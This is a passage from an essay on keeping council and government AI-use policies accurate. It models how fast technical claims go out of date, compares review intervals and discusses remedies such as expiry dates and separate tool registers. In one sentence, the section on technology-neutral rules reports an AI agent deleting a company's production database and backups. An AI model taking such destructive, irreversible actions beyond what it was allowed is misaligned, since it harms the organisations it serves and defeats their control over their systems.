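| 3 months | 24 | 8% | 1% |
| 6 months | 12 | 15% | 2% |
| 12 months | 6 | 27% | 4% |
| 24 months | 3 | 45% | 7% |
| 36 months | 2 | 57% | 10% |

A three-year cycle is therefore tolerable for medical advice that ages at this rate, but it would leave more than half of an AI policy's technical claims outdated on average. The medical figure varies between studies. In *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations*, 25 of 113 recommendations sampled from four Spanish guidelines potentially needed an update after four to five years, which suggests that medical advice can stay current even longer.

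The 18-month figure is an assumption. Claims about what a named product can do probably stay true for less time, and claims about how people behave stay true for much longer, as the password research did. Researchers could measure the figure by dating each claim in a set of old policies and finding when it stopped being true. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, did this for British medical advice during the pandemic, tracking every recommendation from publication to its next update.

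The model also assumes that the text was entirely correct at the start, which is unlikely if the drafters copied it. The template was two years old when Great Yarmouth adopted it. With the same 18-month life, 74% of the claims in a passage that old would already be outdated if nobody had rechecked them. The council's drafters did recheck some of the text, since they replaced the template's list of chatbots with Microsoft Copilot.

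The least realistic assumption is that each review finds every error. Edinburgh reviews its policy every quarter during the first year. Brown records the reviews of June and September 2026 as "Minor Updates", and neither removed the false statement about ChatGPT. If each quarterly review catches only half of the outdated claims, 20% of claims are outdated on average. With a thorough annual review, the average is 27%, but the institution holds only a quarter as many meetings.

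### Remedies that have been tried

Canada's experience suggests that short review intervals are hard to keep. Its federal rules for automated decisions took effect in April 2019, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) provided for a review every six months. The *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended a review every two years, with extra reviews whenever the government's chief information officer asked for them. The current directive has the two-year interval. The longer interval is less alarming than the table implies, because the directive consists mostly of instructions to agencies, and instructions don't become false as descriptions can.

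A review date also has no effect if everyone ignores it. An expiry date still takes effect in that case, because the rule lapses unless somebody renews it, but a council that missed the deadline would then have no rule against pasting medical files into a chatbot. It would be safer to let only the technical statements expire. A policy could keep its ban permanently and put an expiry date on the sentence about what vendors do with prompts. Staff should not rely on that sentence after the date passes.

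Version notes take little effort to write, and they would help more if they quoted what had changed. A note such as "We have withdrawn the claim that information entered into any AI tool may enter the public domain" takes one line, and another council can search its own policy for the same words. It can't do that with a label such as "minor updates". Quoting the change also fits what DellaVigna and colleagues found, since it reduces the correction to an edit in a document the council already has.

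Drafters can make such edits easier by keeping principles apart from technical details. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2026) defines generative AI in an appendix and states flexibility for "unanticipated changes" as a goal. At Edinburgh, information governance staff maintain a separate register of approved tools, so a committee does not have to review the whole policy again for each new product. There is no direct evidence that annexes stay more accurate than main texts, and they could easily become less accurate if the people who approve the policy stop reading them.

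Central technical advice can supply expertise that a council lacks. Edinburgh's policy directs staff to guidance from Britain's cybersecurity agency and its data-protection regulator instead of paraphrasing it. Anyone who follows the links gets the current advice, whereas a paraphrase has to be updated separately. As with a template, a mistake in central advice reaches everybody at once, but a link also delivers the correction. NIST's reversal on passwords shows that even a respected central body can take years to change its advice.

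The most durable rules don't name a technology. A ban on giving confidential information to any company without a suitable contract covers chatbots that don't exist yet. Product lists, detailed descriptions and assumptions about what the software can do go out of date quickly. Socitm's 2023 template deals mainly with what staff type into a tool and what they do with the answer, and offers little guidance on AI agents that act by themselves. Coates' Canons describes one such agent that deleted a company's entire production database and its backups in under nine seconds. A rule requiring the IT department to approve any software before it can change official records would have applied to that agent, even if the rule's drafters had never heard of AI agents.

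When a rule is worded generally, staff may not see that it applies to them. Coates' Canons criticises policies that sort uses into low, medium and high risk without telling employees what they may do in each category. It recommends asking a few employees whether they can understand and apply the policy. Current examples also help, if they are kept where someone will replace them.

### Who would do the work

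Many public bodies lack staff who can judge whether a policy describes AI correctly, which takes more knowledge than using AI does. According to figures that Socitm gathered from other organisations, 95% of English councils were using or experimenting with generative AI in 2025, but 71% of staff in county and unitary councils lack the training they need to use AI.

American cities have similar difficulties. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversaw AI purchases in seven cities. Five of the cities could not develop AI themselves, so they depended on vendors who knew far more about the products than they did. Free and very cheap tools could also bypass the usual purchasing checks, so nobody had to ask the vendor anything. The sample leaned towards large cities, and small ones probably have even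 less expertise.

Socitm's new template assigns duties to 14 groups of people, from senior leaders to suppliers, and requires the policy, every generative AI system and all the associated risk assessments to be reviewed at least once a year. A large city might manage that, but a small council that tried would probably comply only on paper, which is how decoupling begins. It would do better to check only the few technical claims in its policy each year.

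### The case against constant revision

Each revision takes time from lawyers, managers and committees, and staff have to learn what changed. Edinburgh's policy went through 17 numbered versions in two years, three of them after councillors approved it in March 2026. Employees who can't keep up may stop reading. In an American survey that Coates' Canons cites, more than a third of public servants were already unsure whether their organisation had a formal AI policy. Frequent revision deadlines can also lead to token changes, much as people forced to change their passwords made small edits such as "tar!heel2".

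The review model can include this cost. Let c be the cost of one review and h the monthly cost of having every technical claim outdated. For short intervals the share outdated is about rT/2, so the total monthly cost is c/T + hrT/2, which is lowest when

T = √(2c / (hr)).

If one review costs as much as a month with every claim outdated, and claims last 18 months, the best interval between reviews is about six months. This interval varies with the square root of both the review's cost and how long claims last, so it should change less than the technology does. If claims went out of date four times as fast, the institution should review them only twice as often. Doubling the cost of a review lengthens the best interval by about 40%.

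Few institutions could quantify h, and it varies with the claim. An outdated product name does almost no harm, while a false belief about where patients' data goes could do a great deal. Institutions therefore have reason to check a few important claims often and the others rarely. Most corrections change the reason for a rule but not the rule itself, which weakens the objection that revision unsettles people. After Socitm dropped its warning about the public domain, staff still had to keep residents' records out of free chatbots. A council can make a correction like this without telling everyone, and announce only changes in what staff have to do.
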